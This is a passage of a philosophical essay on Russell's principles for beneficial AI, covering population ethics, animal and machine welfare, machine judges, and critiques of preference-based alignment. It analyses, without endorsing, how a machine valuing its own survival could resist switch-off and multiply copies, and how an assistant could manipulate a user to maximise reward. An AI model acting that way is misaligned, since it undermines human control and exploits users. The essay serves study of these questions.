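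If our concern halves with each generation of 25 years, someone living 200 years from now, or eight generations away, counts for 1/256 as much as someone alive today. Suppose a plan gives each of 8 billion living people one extra unit of well-being but takes 200 units from each of 10 billion people living 200 years from now. The gain is 8 billion units and the discounted loss is about 7.8 billion, so the machine would carry out the plan.

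On a wider reading of the first principle, the machine counts the preferences of everyone who will ever live. This removes the bias towards the present, but the machine's actions affect who will ever live, so the principle no longer gives it a fixed set of preferences to maximize. It could count only the people who will exist whatever it does, or also those who will exist under the plan it picks, or even people who never will. Cold Takes' *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths* presents an imaginary dialogue in which one side wants to respect the wishes of merely possible people, including a wish to exist, and the other calls this "super weird". A machine that counted such wishes could do very well by creating as many people as possible and making them easy to please.

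### The non-identity problem

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a difficulty that arises even when a choice doesn't affect how many people will exist. Suppose the machine can either conserve the world's resources or use them up. Using them up raises the well-being of each of the 8 billion people alive today by 5 units. In 200 years there will be 10 billion people either way, each with a well-being of 80 if the machine conserves and 60 if it doesn't. A well-being of 0 means a life barely worth living.

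Using up the resources makes none of the later people worse off, so a loss of 20 units to each of them can't explain why it seems wrong. Parents who conceive a month later have a different child, and the two plans would lead people to take different jobs, live in different places and meet different partners. After 200 years, probably nobody alive under one plan would have been born under the other. A woman living at 60 can't complain that she would have been at 80 if the machine had conserved the resources, because then she would never have been born. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

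Predicting what these people will want doesn't help the machine choose. Whichever plan it picks, there will be 10 billion people who are glad it did, much as Bob would have approved of conspiracy theories once he believed them.

Some philosophers conclude that an act can be bad only if it is worse for some particular person. This fits how governments usually reason. The Economist quotes the philosopher John Broome as observing that when governments value saving someone's life, they leave out any children that person might go on to have. Even Britain's guidelines on infertility treatment focus on the benefits to the mother and exclude the value of the child.

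But on this view the machine should use up the resources, since that benefits 8 billion people and is worse for nobody. The view also has trouble with a child who would live in constant pain, with a wellbeing of −50, say. Creating her doesn't give her a worse life than another she could have had, yet it is plainly wrong. Defenders usually add an asymmetry, on which a bad life is a reason against creating someone but a good life isn't a reason in favour.

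The asymmetry seems to give a machine that plans for centuries a reason to let humanity die out. Every generation includes some bad lives, and on this view they count against having another generation, while the good lives don't count in favour. Knutsson accepts that the best population size is zero, though partly because he denies that positive well-being exists at all. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, argues that the asymmetry doesn't support the conclusion that people should stop having children. Russell recalls Karl Popper's 1945 proposal that we should minimize suffering, and Ninian Smart's reply that the best way to do so would be to make the human race extinct. He thinks AI researchers should study such exchanges carefully.

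### How many people there should be

Russell introduces the question of how many people there should be with Thanos, the villain of the film *Avengers: Infinity War*. Thanos believes that halving the population would make those who remained more than twice as happy, and he acts on it. Russell calls this the kind of naïve calculation that gives utilitarianism a bad name.

Killing half of humanity, as Thanos proposes, could raise total well-being. If 8 billion people have a well-being of 10, and 4 billion survivors would have 21, the total rises from 80 billion to 84 billion. Thanos is presumably wrong about the 21, since grieving survivors would have to run the world with half the doctors and farmers. But a machine that maximized the total would have to check his forecast before objecting to the killing, and most people wouldn't. Asking who is harmed helps in this case, because 4 billion particular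 people would lose their lives.

Russell notes that the philosopher Henry Sidgwick apparently held in 1874 that we should adjust the size of the population to maximize total happiness. This needn't mean having more people. According to Crooked Timber's *Utilitarianism* (2026), all the early utilitarians from Bentham to Mill favoured limiting the population, because they accepted Malthus's claim that unlimited growth would reduce most people to subsistence. *Population Ethics* calls it an open empirical question whether an extra person would now raise or lower overall well-being. It adds that Sidgwick's view mainly implies, in practice, that we should take the survival of civilization very seriously, since an enormous number of people could live good lives in the future.

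Comparing populations by total wellbeing becomes a problem when the larger total comes from a great many people with little wellbeing each. For example, 1 trillion people at a wellbeing of 1 have a larger total than 10 billion people at 80, assuming nobody would exist in both populations.

| View | 10 billion people at 80 | 1 trillion people at 1 | Better population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total well-being | 800 billion | 1,000 billion | The second |
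| Average well-being | 80 | 1 | The first |
| Only harm to particular people | Nobody is worse off than they would have been | Nobody is worse off than they would have been | Neither |

Parfit called the first result the Repugnant Conclusion. Russell explains how to reach it through steps that each seem reasonable. For any population of very happy people, he says, a population twice as large and very slightly less happy seems better. If 10 billion people start at 80 points of happiness and each doubling lowers everyone's happiness by one point, then after 79 doublings there are about 6 × 10³³ people, each at 1 point.

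The average view avoids this but gives bad answers in other cases. Suppose we could add a billion people at 70 to the 10 billion at 80. The average would fall to about 79.1. Adding a million people in agony, at −100, would lower it only to about 79.98. If a machine that maximized the average had to add one group or the other, it would therefore choose the million in agony over the billion with good lives.

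The average view also implies that one person with a slightly better life is preferable to any number of people with very good lives. Crooked Timber's *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023) replies that this is untrue and faulty analysis, because humans are social animals and a solitary person can manage little more than bare existence. It argues that Parfit's cases appeal to intuitions about situations that can't exist in an actual society. This objection is reasonable for a case involving 6 × 10³³ people, but Eckersley points out that the same conflicts arise on a small scale. A system that helps a hospital allocate doctors' time and laboratory tests already trades off the length and quality of people's lives and their fertility.

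The total view also needs a zero point, which preferences don't supply. When the number of people is fixed, adding a point to everyone's scale doesn't change how plans rank, because every plan gains equally, but when the number varies, the choice of zero can determine which plan is better. Suppose we have set the level at which life is worth living a quarter of a point too low. The smaller population then has a total of 10 billion × 79.75 = 797.5 billion and the larger one 1 trillion × 0.75 = 750 billion, so the smaller one is better after all.

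The machine can't learn where that level is by watching Harriet. Her choices show which future she prefers, but she has never been able to choose between living and not having been born. Russell's suggested scale for comparing people puts immediate death at 0. That zero makes sense when everyone is already alive, but someone may want to go on living and still think it would have been no loss if she had never existed.

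### Eckersley's case for uncertain objectives

Russell suspects that we are missing some fundamental axioms for choosing between populations of different sizes. For a summary of existing ones he refers readers to Eckersley, whose paper suggests that we already have too many. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems in which a handful of attractive conditions turn out to contradict each other. The simplest one that Eckersley describes involves four populations:

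1. 10 billion people at 80.
2. The same 10 billion at 81, plus 990 billion others at 1.
3. 1 trillion people at 2.
4. 1 trillion people at 3.

The second population seems no worse than the first, because the original people gain and the others have lives worth living. The third seems at least as good as the second, because it is perfectly equal and nearly everyone gains. Anyone who doubts this can make the worse-off group larger, since the condition requires only that some size is large enough. The fourth is better than the third, because everyone is better off. But the first seems at least as good as the fourth, because a flourishing population seems better than any number of barely worthwhile lives. These four judgements form a cycle, so at least one must be false. Adding an axiom can't remove the contradiction, though it might help us decide which judgement to give up.

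Arrhenius also proved that any complete ranking of populations has at least one of six unwelcome implications. These include the Repugnant Conclusion and the implication that a population can be better than one of the same size in which everyone is happier. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the verdict that such cases are "a serious challenge to the existence of a satisfactory moral theory".

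Eckersley argues that a machine can't avoid the problem by learning from people instead of starting with a formula, because the same conflict will appear in its supervisors' answers. If the machine shows Harriet the four populations two at a time, her choices may well form the same circle. No set of utilities would then fit all her answers, so the machine would have to treat at least one of them as a mistake, and it couldn't tell which one by watching her choose.

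Some philosophers accept one of the unwelcome conclusions. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of these conclusions into a machine while people disagree so much. He recommends giving the machine an uncertain objective instead, and describes two versions of this approach.

In the first, the machine can judge that two outcomes are incomparable. At least two judgements in the circle have to stay undecided, because if the machine were sure of three, it would follow that the fourth is false. Eckersley cites Broome's idea that the level of wellbeing above which a life adds value is vague. If that level might be anywhere from 0 to 10, the machine can't rank 10 billion people at 80 against 1 trillion at 1, because which is better depends on whether the level is above or below about 0.2.

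In the second version, the machine assigns probabilities, such as a 70 percent chance that one outcome is better than another. Eckersley proves a limit on how confident the machine can be. Whatever the true ranking is, at least one of the four judgements is false. Their probabilities of being false must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one judgement has a 25 percent or greater chance of being false. For a circle of n judgements, that minimum is 1/n.

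The machine can still go wrong in how it uses these probabilities. Suppose it gives each of the four judgements a 75 percent chance of being true, and moves to another population whenever it is at least 70 percent sure that the new one is no worse. If it meets the options one at a time, it will cycle through the four populations forever. Eckersley suggests a better rule, under which the machine takes the action most likely to be best if its lead in probability over the next one is large enough, and otherwise asks for supervision. If it compares all four options at once, each may have only a 25 percent chance of being best, so it asks for supervision.

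Eckersley also conjectures that uncertainty would make powerful machines less dangerous, which is close to Russell's reason for the second principle. Eckersley thinks machines with certain, open-ended objectives will nearly always try to disempower others, while those with uncertain objectives won't unless the others threaten a wide range of goals. He doesn't prove either claim, and the off-switch game suggests that the claim about uncertain objectives needs more conditions, since uncertainty makes a machine defer only if it expects to learn something by deferring.

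### Whether the second principle covers this uncertainty

Russell's machine is uncertain about what people prefer, and some fact about Harriet would usually resolve that uncertainty. Uncertainty about population is different, because the machine could know every living person's preferences and still not know how to compare 10 billion lives with a trillion. Deferring to Harriet helped the robot in the hotel example because she knew whether she wanted the booking. Nobody knows which theory of population is right, so a machine that defers to her on that question has no reason to expect a better decision than it could make itself.

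Russell considers the more direct approach of giving each moral theory a probability and maximizing "expected moral value". He doubts that probabilities make sense for moral theories in the way they do for tomorrow's weather. Even if they do, the theories have no common scale. Suppose a machine assigns a probability of 99 percent to the average view and 1 percent to the total view. On the average view the smaller population is better by 79, and on the total view the larger one is better by 200 billion. The total view then determines the choice despite its low probability, because 1 percent of 200 billion is far more than 99 percent of 79. Eckersley objects that fixed exchange rates between a total and an average make no conceptual sense. A rate that looks right for today's population might leave the average with no influence once the population grows.

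A defender of the principles could say that people's preferences include views about population and about how to settle such questions. The machine could then help people deliberate in a way they endorse and act on the outcome, which is a sensible way to avoid imposing the designers' theory. But only people alive at the time would take part, and they have an interest in using resources themselves. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether their preferences may override the interests of people born later.

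Russell concludes that we have to resolve the moral uncertainty before we make such momentous decisions or entrust them to machines. This seems right for choices such as whether to fill other planets with people. It can't apply to every decision that affects who is born, because nearly all large policies do. The theories agree about many of these policies. For example, if the number of people stays the same, the total and average views both favour conserving resources, and only the view that nobody is harmed opposes it. A machine could act where most plausible theories agree and leave other decisions to people, though its designers would have to decide which theories are plausible.

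### How animals count

Unlike future people, animals have behaviour that a machine can observe. A hen that keeps pushing at a heavy door to reach a nest gives a machine some evidence of how much she wants to get there. Inverse reinforcement learning began with animals. Russell writes that in 1997 he and two colleagues wanted to train simulated insects to move like real ones, but didn't know what reward flies and cockroaches were maximizing. He later realized that they should work out the reward from the insects' behaviour.

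Russell leaves animals' preferences out of his principles by choice, not because machines can't learn them. He says that the first principle makes a machine beneficial to humans "rather than to, say, cockroaches", and that we have to specify who benefits. He argues that human preferences already include the well-being of animals. Making machines count animals' preferences as well, he says, would mean building machines "that care more about animals than humans do", a position he calls difficult to sustain. He adds that much of the harm we do to animals comes from short-sighted decisions that also hurt us, and that far-sighted machines would help us avoid those decisions. If we come to care more about animals, the machines will adapt.

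The point about short-sightedness is plausible for overfishing and deforestation, but it applies less to animals whose suffering is profitable. Suppose a planning system on a farm can cut costs by giving 1,000 hens less space. Each hen loses 100 units of well-being, and people gain 200 units in total from cheaper eggs. Suppose also that people's combined concern gives a hen's well-being a thousandth of the weight of a person's. The hens' loss then counts as 1,000 × 100 × 0.001 = 100, which is less than people's gain, so the system reduces their space. If it counted the hens directly, with the same weight as people, their loss would be 100,000, or 500 times the gain.

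The result changes once the weight rises above 0.002, so it depends heavily on how the system estimates people's concern. Harriet may buy the cheapest eggs every week and also vote to ban cages. Her shopping suggests a low weight and her vote a higher one, and the system needs a theory of human error to decide which better reflects her concern. The weight also depends on how many people pay attention to the animal. A hen at a popular petting zoo would get more weight than an identical hen in a shed that nobody visits.

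AI ethicists rarely propose counting animals directly. Singer and Tse (2023), in *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*, found no discussion of animals in 77 university courses on AI or computer ethics. They found it in 7 of more than 200 papers and books, and in one of 72 statements of AI principles, the Serbian government's. Authors far more often mentioned the welfare of conscious machines, which so far are hypothetical. In *AI's Innate Bias Against Animals* (2025), Tse called chatbots and robots a setback for animal welfare that could still become a step forward.

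Peter Singer has long argued that similar interests deserve equal consideration whatever the species. But *Peter Singer's first published piece on AI* quotes a passage in which he and Tse stress that their case is relevant to everyone who thinks animals' interests matter somewhat. Russell's machine gives those interests some weight, and the disagreement is about whether that weight should depend on what people happen to feel.

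### Whether human concern is enough

Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, criticizes coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under this proposal, a very powerful AI would do what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished we were. Russell says in his notes that this is broadly similar to his first principle. Moret wants the AI to take the interests of all sentient beings into account directly.

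Moret asks us to imagine an AI that extrapolates only men's wishes. Women would still count to the extent that men cared about them, and after enough reflection men might care about them equally. Hardly anyone would accept such an AI, because women would suffer if men turned out not to care enough. Moret argues that animals are in the same position when only human wishes count. He thinks the risk is even greater for animals, because people tend to care less about beings unlike themselves, and factory farming shows how much suffering people will cause for a small benefit.

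The comparison also shows a gap in Russell's argument. A defender of the men-only machine could say that counting women directly would mean that men should build machines that care more about women than men do. If that argument doesn't justify leaving out women, it can't justify leaving out hens without further support. Russell could say that hens matter less than people, and many would agree, but he would need to defend that moral claim separately from his point about who builds the machines.

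Russell's reply is stronger as a prediction. People are unlikely to build or buy machines that override them for the sake of chickens, just as they are unlikely to buy a robot that leaves at dinner time to help people in Somalia. But people do accept some limits on how they treat animals. Many countries have cruelty laws that bind even owners who would rather ignore them, and some voters may support these laws because they don't trust themselves to consider animal welfare when they shop. If most people want machines to be kinder to animals than people themselves are, Russell's principles already allow for that. If they don't, designers must either override human preferences to protect animals or accept whatever happens to animals without that protection.

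Russell says that counting every animal equally would "certainly be catastrophic", because Antarctic krill outnumber us by fifty thousand to one. Even a small weight could be too much, since krill as a group would matter as much as humanity if each counted for 1/50,000 of a person. *Moral value for sentient animals alas not yet* explores several ways of giving animals moral value in their own right, and finds it very hard to design one that doesn't lead to human extinction, mass extinctions of animals, ecological collapse or ludicrous outcomes. Moret grants that other considerations could outweigh his reasons in practice, and that it isn't clear which proposal would be best to try.

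These are good reasons against equal weights, but they don't show that an animal's weight should depend only on how much people care about it. A designer could instead forbid the system to cause severe suffering for a trivial gain. That would protect the hens without letting the interests of krill dominate every decision. Somebody would have to decide which animals can suffer and what counts as severe, and the second isn't a question for science alone.

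A farmer's choices can also affect which animals exist. A farmer who switches to the smaller space may also order a different breed, so the hens who live there would never have hatched otherwise. If only harm to particular individuals counts, the switch harms none of these hens, provided their lives are at least barely worth living. On the total view, a farm with a vast number of such hens could be better than a small one where the hens do well.

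### Machines that might be sentient

A machine that follows the first principle attaches, in Russell's words, "absolutely no intrinsic value to its own well-being or even its own existence". It has reason to protect itself only because people would lose something if it broke. This is harmless as long as the machine feels nothing. If it could suffer, its suffering, like an animal's, would count only as far as people cared about it. Russell's notes cite the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that we might cause conscious machines to suffer without realizing they are conscious.

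Moret describes a powerful AI that creates sentient subprograms to help with its work, or runs detailed simulations of human history or of wild animals for research. He argues that if human wishes were all that counted, this AI might cause suffering on an astronomical scale. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, review three books about which beings matter morally and consider the opposite danger, that the combined interests of insects or of near-future AI systems might outweigh our own.

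It isn't obvious which machines would qualify. In an interview with Qureshi and Wiblin, Mogensen separates the question of whether consciousness alone is enough for moral standing from the question of whether it is enough in a being that also has sophisticated mental abilities, as a conscious AI system probably would. Behaviour is also weaker evidence of feeling in machines than in hens. A language model trained on human writing can produce convincing complaints whether or not it feels anything, and its developers can train it to stop complaining.

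Russell's reason for leaving out the machine's own well-being doesn't apply to animals. Any preference for its own survival gives a machine an incentive that isn't strictly aligned with human well-being. Suppose a system weighs its own well-being at a thousandth of a person's and would lose 50 units by being switched off. That adds 0.05 to the case for staying on. If a million copies are running and one switch controls them all, it adds 50,000, and the system could increase this by making more copies.

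People could protect sentient machines without giving them a stake in their own survival. For example, people could limit how many they build or forbid experiments that might cause suffering, and the machines would still let people switch them off. This would preserve human control, which Russell cares about most, but it would leave the machines dependent on our goodwill and even less able than the hens to show us that we had misjudged what they feel.

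## A machine judge and goods that are not satisfied preferences

If some goods don't consist in satisfied preferences, a machine could count the preferences of every person, animal and future generation and still overlook those goods. Tasioulas argues that such goods exist by comparing cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. A patient mostly wants an accurate diagnosis and may not care whether a doctor or a program makes it. But Tasioulas thinks we would lose something important if machines sentenced criminals, even if their sentences were less biased than a human judge's.

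### What a defendant would lose

Suppose a court has convicted Ben of burglary, and that human judges miss the right sentence by eight months on average while a machine misses it by three. Tasioulas thinks using the machine would sacrifice the reciprocity among fellow citizens that is central to the rule of law. He doesn't develop this idea in the essay, but one way to understand it is that a human judge lives under the law she applies. Someone could burgle her house, and she could be tried for a crime herself, neither of which could happen to the machine.

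Ben might also not get an explanation he can understand. The court could show him how the machine weighed a thousand facts about him, but that wouldn't tell him why he deserves prison. He needs a reason he can recognize as one, such as that he broke in while a family was asleep upstairs. Language models can now write such reasons fluently, but Spizzirri (2026) points out in *The Specification Trap* that a system trained to explain itself clearly may produce convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its decision. A court could test for this by changing one fact at a time. If the machine gives the same sentence when the house was empty, the sleeping family wasn't its reason. Some human judges would presumably fail this test too.

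Finally, nobody can hold a machine to account as they can a human judge. A defender could say that the officials who bought the machine would answer for it, and Tasioulas allows that machines might be only the "proximate" decision-makers. This helps if the machine is unfair to thousands of people, but it helps Ben less, because the minister can't tell him why he got 26 months instead of 20.

Tasioulas doesn't claim that these losses always outweigh accuracy. If a judge's prejudice would add two years to Ben's sentence, Ben could sensibly ask for the machine. The example only needs to show that the accuracy of a sentence isn't all that matters, and it does this well.

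### Plural values, procedures and participation

Tasioulas proposes what he calls a humanistic ethics as an alternative to maximizing preferences. It starts from the claim that there are many values and no master value behind them. Achievement, understanding, friendship and play all make a person's life go better, while justice, fairness and charity concern what we owe each other. He argues that even human rights can't be the master value, because mercy matters although nobody has a right to it.

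Some of these values are also incommensurable, meaning they can't be measured on a common scale. Suppose Harriet is choosing between becoming a teacher and becoming a surgeon. Both would suit her better than accountancy, but neither is better than the other. They aren't exactly equal either. If they were, an extra £500 a year for surgeons would make surgery the better choice for her, but it doesn't.

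This affects how much we should value a machine's consistency. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in human judgements, including judges' sentences. Tasioulas replies that some of what looks like noise may be acceptable. Suppose any sentence from 20 to 28 months would be reasonable for Ben's burglary, and five judges would give him 16, 22, 24, 27 and 32 months. A machine that always gives 24 removes all the variation, but only the judges who said 16 and 32 made a mistake. Ben could still complain if he got 27 months and an equally guilty accomplice got 22. Tasioulas accepts that courts have to balance consistency against other values, and he doubts that one balance is always best.

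He also objects that Kahneman and his co-authors treat bail mainly as a prediction of whether the accused will flee or reoffend. Suppose Ann has a 12 percent chance of missing her trial and Ben 10 percent. A system that ranked them only by risk would release Ben first, even if Ann faced a much less serious charge and had three small children at home.

Tasioulas also holds that people live well by engaging successfully in worthwhile activities, not just by ending up satisfied. A government could make people happy by putting a drug in the water supply, without their doing anything more than drinking it. Similarly, he thinks a basic income wouldn't be enough for people who lost their jobs to machines unless they could find as much fulfilment in art, friendship, play or religion. He values voting for more than the decisions it produces, because taking part affirms that citizens are free and equal.

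### Whether a broad notion of preference already covers this

Russell's defenders have a strong reply. Preferences, in his sense, rank whole futures, and a future includes how things come about as well as how they turn out. If Ben wants a human judge, he gives a lower rank to a future in which a machine sentences him. If Harriet wants to write a novel, a machine can't satisfy that preference by writing one for her. Most people would hate to learn that the government had drugged their water, so a machine that served their preferences wouldn't drug it.

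The mathematics allows this too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that a utility function over whole sequences of events can express the wish to keep a promise, which depends on what somebody said earlier. The paper adds that the usual reward function in reinforcement learning can't easily do this, because it scores each moment separately. But many more functions over whole sequences fit the same behaviour, which makes it even harder to infer what someone wants than it was with Harriet's lost queen.

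If the machine can work out what Ben wants, it can treat a fair hearing as one good among others. Suppose a human hearing is worth 8 units to him and the machine's greater accuracy is worth 5. He then gets a human judge. If the hearing were worth only 3, he would get the machine. This seems fair enough, as long as the choice affects only Ben.

But does a fair hearing matter because Ben wants it, or does he want it because it matters? In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks a similar question about whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy. Unlike a taste for coffee, Ben's wish for a hearing is based on reasons. A judge has to listen to him and answer for what she decides. If he found out that she only signs what a machine puts in front of her, he would probably stop caring whether she was in the room. This suggests that he wants the hearing because he thinks it matters.

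A defender can accept this and say that it makes no practical difference. If well-informed people want fair hearings because hearings matter, a machine that satisfies their preferences will provide them. This is right when people want what they have reason to want, but they don't always. Suppose that abolishing hearings would save each of a million taxpayers a little and harm each of 500 defendants a great deal. If the total savings outweigh the total harm, the machine abolishes hearings, for the same reason it would have let the lions into the arena. If the court owes each defendant a hearing, a tiny saving for everyone else isn't a good enough reason to refuse it.

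People may also stop wanting something that still matters. Tasioulas cites a 2021 poll in which 51 percent of Europeans favoured replacing at least some of their members of parliament with AI. If self-government matters only because people want it, such results are a reason for a machine to take over those seats. Tasioulas thinks the voters might be wrong, and that other citizens should try to change their minds.

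The defender could say that a poll answer shows little about what people would want if they were informed and had thought about it. But this reply, like Harsanyi's corrections, needs a standard from outside the preferences. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that someone has to say what counts as full information, or which choices to set aside as products of addiction.

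People can also get what they prefer without governing themselves. Suppose the machine calculates that voting is worth 8 units to people and leaving policy to the machine is worth 6, so it lets the election go ahead. If next year's figures are 5 and 6, it cancels the election. People get what they prefer in both years, but they don't govern themselves in either, because the machine decides whether they vote. Giving more weight to people's wish for authority would make cancellations rarer, but the machine would still decide. Harriet's off switch had the same problem, since a robot that obeys only after calculating that obedience is best hasn't given her control.

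The broad notion of preference can include fair procedures and active lives among the things people want. It can deal with the happiness drug if people object to it. But it can't explain why a court must hear a defendant whom most people would rather not hear.

### Four assumptions about preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, argues that most alignment research shares these problems. It groups four theses under the label "preferentist" and gives an objection and an alternative to each.

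| Thesis | Main objection | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| People act roughly so as to maximize the satisfaction of their preferences | People form preferences from reasons and values, and sometimes have no preference between two options | Model how people evaluate options and weigh their values |
| Rational agents maximize expected utility, and AI systems should too | Rationality doesn't require this, and the theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable | Build systems whose preferences are consistent within a task but not across all tasks |
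| A system is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences | Preferences change, depend on the setting, and can be unacceptable | Use norms that suit the system's role |
| A system is aligned with many people if it satisfies their combined preferences | Preferences are hard to compare, the calculation is intractable, and developers have no incentive to be impartial | Use norms that the people affected negotiate |

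The objection to the first thesis is that a preference shows only which of two options someone ranks higher. Suppose Ann and Ben both rank a human judge above a machine, Ann because she wants someone to listen to her and Ben because he hopes for leniency. A new court then offers a lenient human judge who decides from the case file without meeting anyone. Ben will probably accept, but Ann probably won't. A machine that had stored only their rankings couldn't have predicted that difference.

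The paper also suggests a way to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. A machine could assume that people use their limited time and attention sensibly, and give more weight to choices they have thought about for longer. It could then explain why Harriet overlooked the threat to her queen without supposing that she wanted to lose. This assumption seems good, though designers would still have to supply it.

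The objection to the second thesis has to answer a well-known argument that people without complete preferences will lose money. Suppose Harriet has an offer of the surgeon's job with the extra £500. She doesn't prefer it to teaching, so she agrees to swap it for a teaching job. She doesn't prefer teaching to the surgeon's job without the £500 either, so she swaps again and ends up £500 worse off. But she can avoid this loss by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Since she gave up the surgeon's job with the extra £500, she refuses it without the money. She can therefore be rational without a utility function that ranks every career.

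In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found that these assumptions were common in 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. Of those papers, 79 percent neither defined nor described values, 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87 percent used some form of utility maximization. The sample probably overstates how much the whole field relies on preferences, because they chose from papers that cited four influential ones, three of which are about learning from human preferences or feedback.

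Their readers also disagreed fairly often. The paper reports average agreement of about 85 percent, but the rates it lists for individual questions average only about 70 percent. Agreement was about 85 percent on the questions about preferences and utility, so those findings look reasonably solid. The survey shows that many others share Russell's view, but it can't show that the view is wrong.

### Whether there is a utility function to find

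Russell might say that his machine already allows for doubts about what people value. Spizzirri replies that doubt about which utility function Harriet has is different from doubt about whether she has one. An assistance game can represent only the first kind of doubt, because it assumes that she has a utility function.

Her choice of career illustrates the difference. Suppose a robot that uses the noisily rational model from the off-switch game observes that she leans towards teaching half the time and surgery the other half. It concludes that the two careers have equal utility for her. If surgery then comes with a bonus worth β to her, the model predicts that she will lean towards surgery 73 percent of the time. But she still leans each way half the time, even though she always takes the bonus when the jobs are otherwise the same. The robot can keep its model by assuming that she is much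 worse at comparing careers than salaries. It then treats her hesitation as difficulty working out her own utilities, though there may be no fact about what they are.

Spizzirri relies here on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. Spizzirri sometimes writes as if Berlin had settled the question, but philosophers still dispute it. Even so, a cautious machine needs to give Berlin's view some probability, which it can't do if its prior consists entirely of utility functions.

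Designers could let the machine keep several scales and treat some options as incomparable, much as Eckersley proposed for populations. Spizzirri calls this an improvement but thinks it only postpones the problem. When the machine acts, it still has to weigh the values, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person, and it can't ask about everything. This is a serious difficulty for a system that moderates millions of posts a day and has to trade free expression against safety in many of them.

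The problem is less serious for Harriet's career, because her robot can leave the decision to her. But the second principle doesn't provide the right reason for doing so, because if teaching and surgery are incommensurable, she has no hidden answer for the robot to learn. Tasioulas offers a better reason, which is that people express and develop their characters by choosing between reasonable paths. On his view, the choice should be hers even if the robot knows everything about her that she does.

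Spizzirri's remedy is a system whose values, and the concepts it uses to understand them, keep developing through interaction with people. He grants that Russell's approach improves on a fixed objective, and that nobody yet knows whether his own remedy is achievable.

### What a role-based assistant would do

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that companies already train systems to meet norms, even when they describe this as learning preferences. The people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or true, rather than whether they would enjoy it. The paper proposes making this explicit by asking what a good assistant would do. The table compares such an assistant with one that maximizes its estimate of Harriet's preferences.

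| Situation | Preference-maximizing assistant | Role-based assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Harriet can't decide between teaching and surgery | Estimates which has the higher utility and recommends it | Helps her understand both and takes no view on which is best |
| She is angry and wants to ruin a colleague's reputation | Helps, if she wants it enough and won't regret it | Tries to dissuade her and refuses to harm the colleague directly |
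| Her values are starting to change | Needs a rule for which Harriet to serve | Leaves her room to explore and reflect, without manipulating or restricting her |

Russell's machine would often behave like the role-based one, because it is uncertain about Harriet's preferences, as the paper also expects a good assistant to be, and because she may well prefer to make up her own mind. The two differ when her preferences give Russell's machine no reason for restraint. If Harriet feels no remorse about her colleague, a loyal robot has no reason to refuse, but an assistant that follows the norms of its role still does.

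The paper also explains why an assistant's design may work against the norm on manipulation. Suppose an assistant earns 5 points an hour for helping with tax returns and 8 for small talk, and maximizes its total. It then has an incentive to keep Harriet chatting. The paper suggests building the assistant so that it treats futures with different instructions as incomparable. The assistant would then do each task as well as it could without favouring one over another. The paper says it is unclear how engineers could do this at scale.

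For sentencing, this approach would start from what a judge's role requires, such as hearing both sides, giving reasons and answering to an appeal court. People might conclude that no machine can fill that role but that a machine could be useful in a smaller one, such as warning a judge when her sentence is far from those in similar cases. This would remove some of the worst inconsistency while leaving Ben with a human judge who has to explain herself.

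The people affected by a system are supposed to agree on its norms, but they may not. The paper accepts this and suggests using norms they would hypothetically agree to, which somebody then has to work out. It also says that designers should be able to justify the norms to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Deciding which objections are reasonable takes moral judgement, so designers still have to make the choices they faced with cruel preferences, but the proposal makes those choices easier for others to see and challenge. Agreeing on rules for a courtroom is also probably easier than agreeing on a scale that compares everything everyone cares about.

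### Richer models of value

Edelman and colleagues want machines to use what they call thick models of value, which represent why people value things. Someone who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to pressure, and a ranking of her preferences would be the same in both cases. If she says she wants to live healthily, an assistant with a thick model would ask what she cares about in health. She might care about the pleasure of moving about rather than living as long as possible.

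Their main example is moral graph elicitation, which co-author Oliver Klingefjord developed with others. A language model interviews people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants first wanted it to tell her not to have one, because the Bible says so. When they reflected on what they would consider in choosing an answer, they mentioned things like whether she could talk to trusted people with more experience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by following one value instead of another, and an algorithm used these judgements to find the values they considered wisest. Edelman and colleagues report that 89 percent of a representative sample of Americans called the process and its result fair, even if their own value didn't win.

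This result is encouraging, given how divisive some of the questions were. But people can find an interview fair and still object when a machine acts on it. The method also filters out slogans and wishes that only serve some further end. A participant who sincerely believes that scripture settles the question might say that the interviewer had replaced her value with a milder one. Edelman and colleagues compare their models to a grammar, which shapes how people express values without dictating which ones they hold. The comparison is only partly right, because these filters, unlike a grammar, can exclude people's opinions. The researchers describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

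Smart and colleagues look to anthropology instead. They cite David Graeber's suggestion that value is how people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves, in a form their society recognizes. Designers could use such research to learn what a court hearing means to the people who attend one. But Smart and colleagues only sketch the alternatives, and describing a community's values accurately doesn't show that they are good, since some communities have valued the public humiliation of offenders.

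Russell could adopt much of this as a better way to learn preferences, since he counts what people say as behaviour. He would still disagree with Tasioulas about what a machine should do when someone's preferences conflict with good reasons. A thick model can record that a hearing matters because the judge has to answer to the defendant, but its designers have to decide whether that reason still counts once people stop caring about it.

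### People who are served too well

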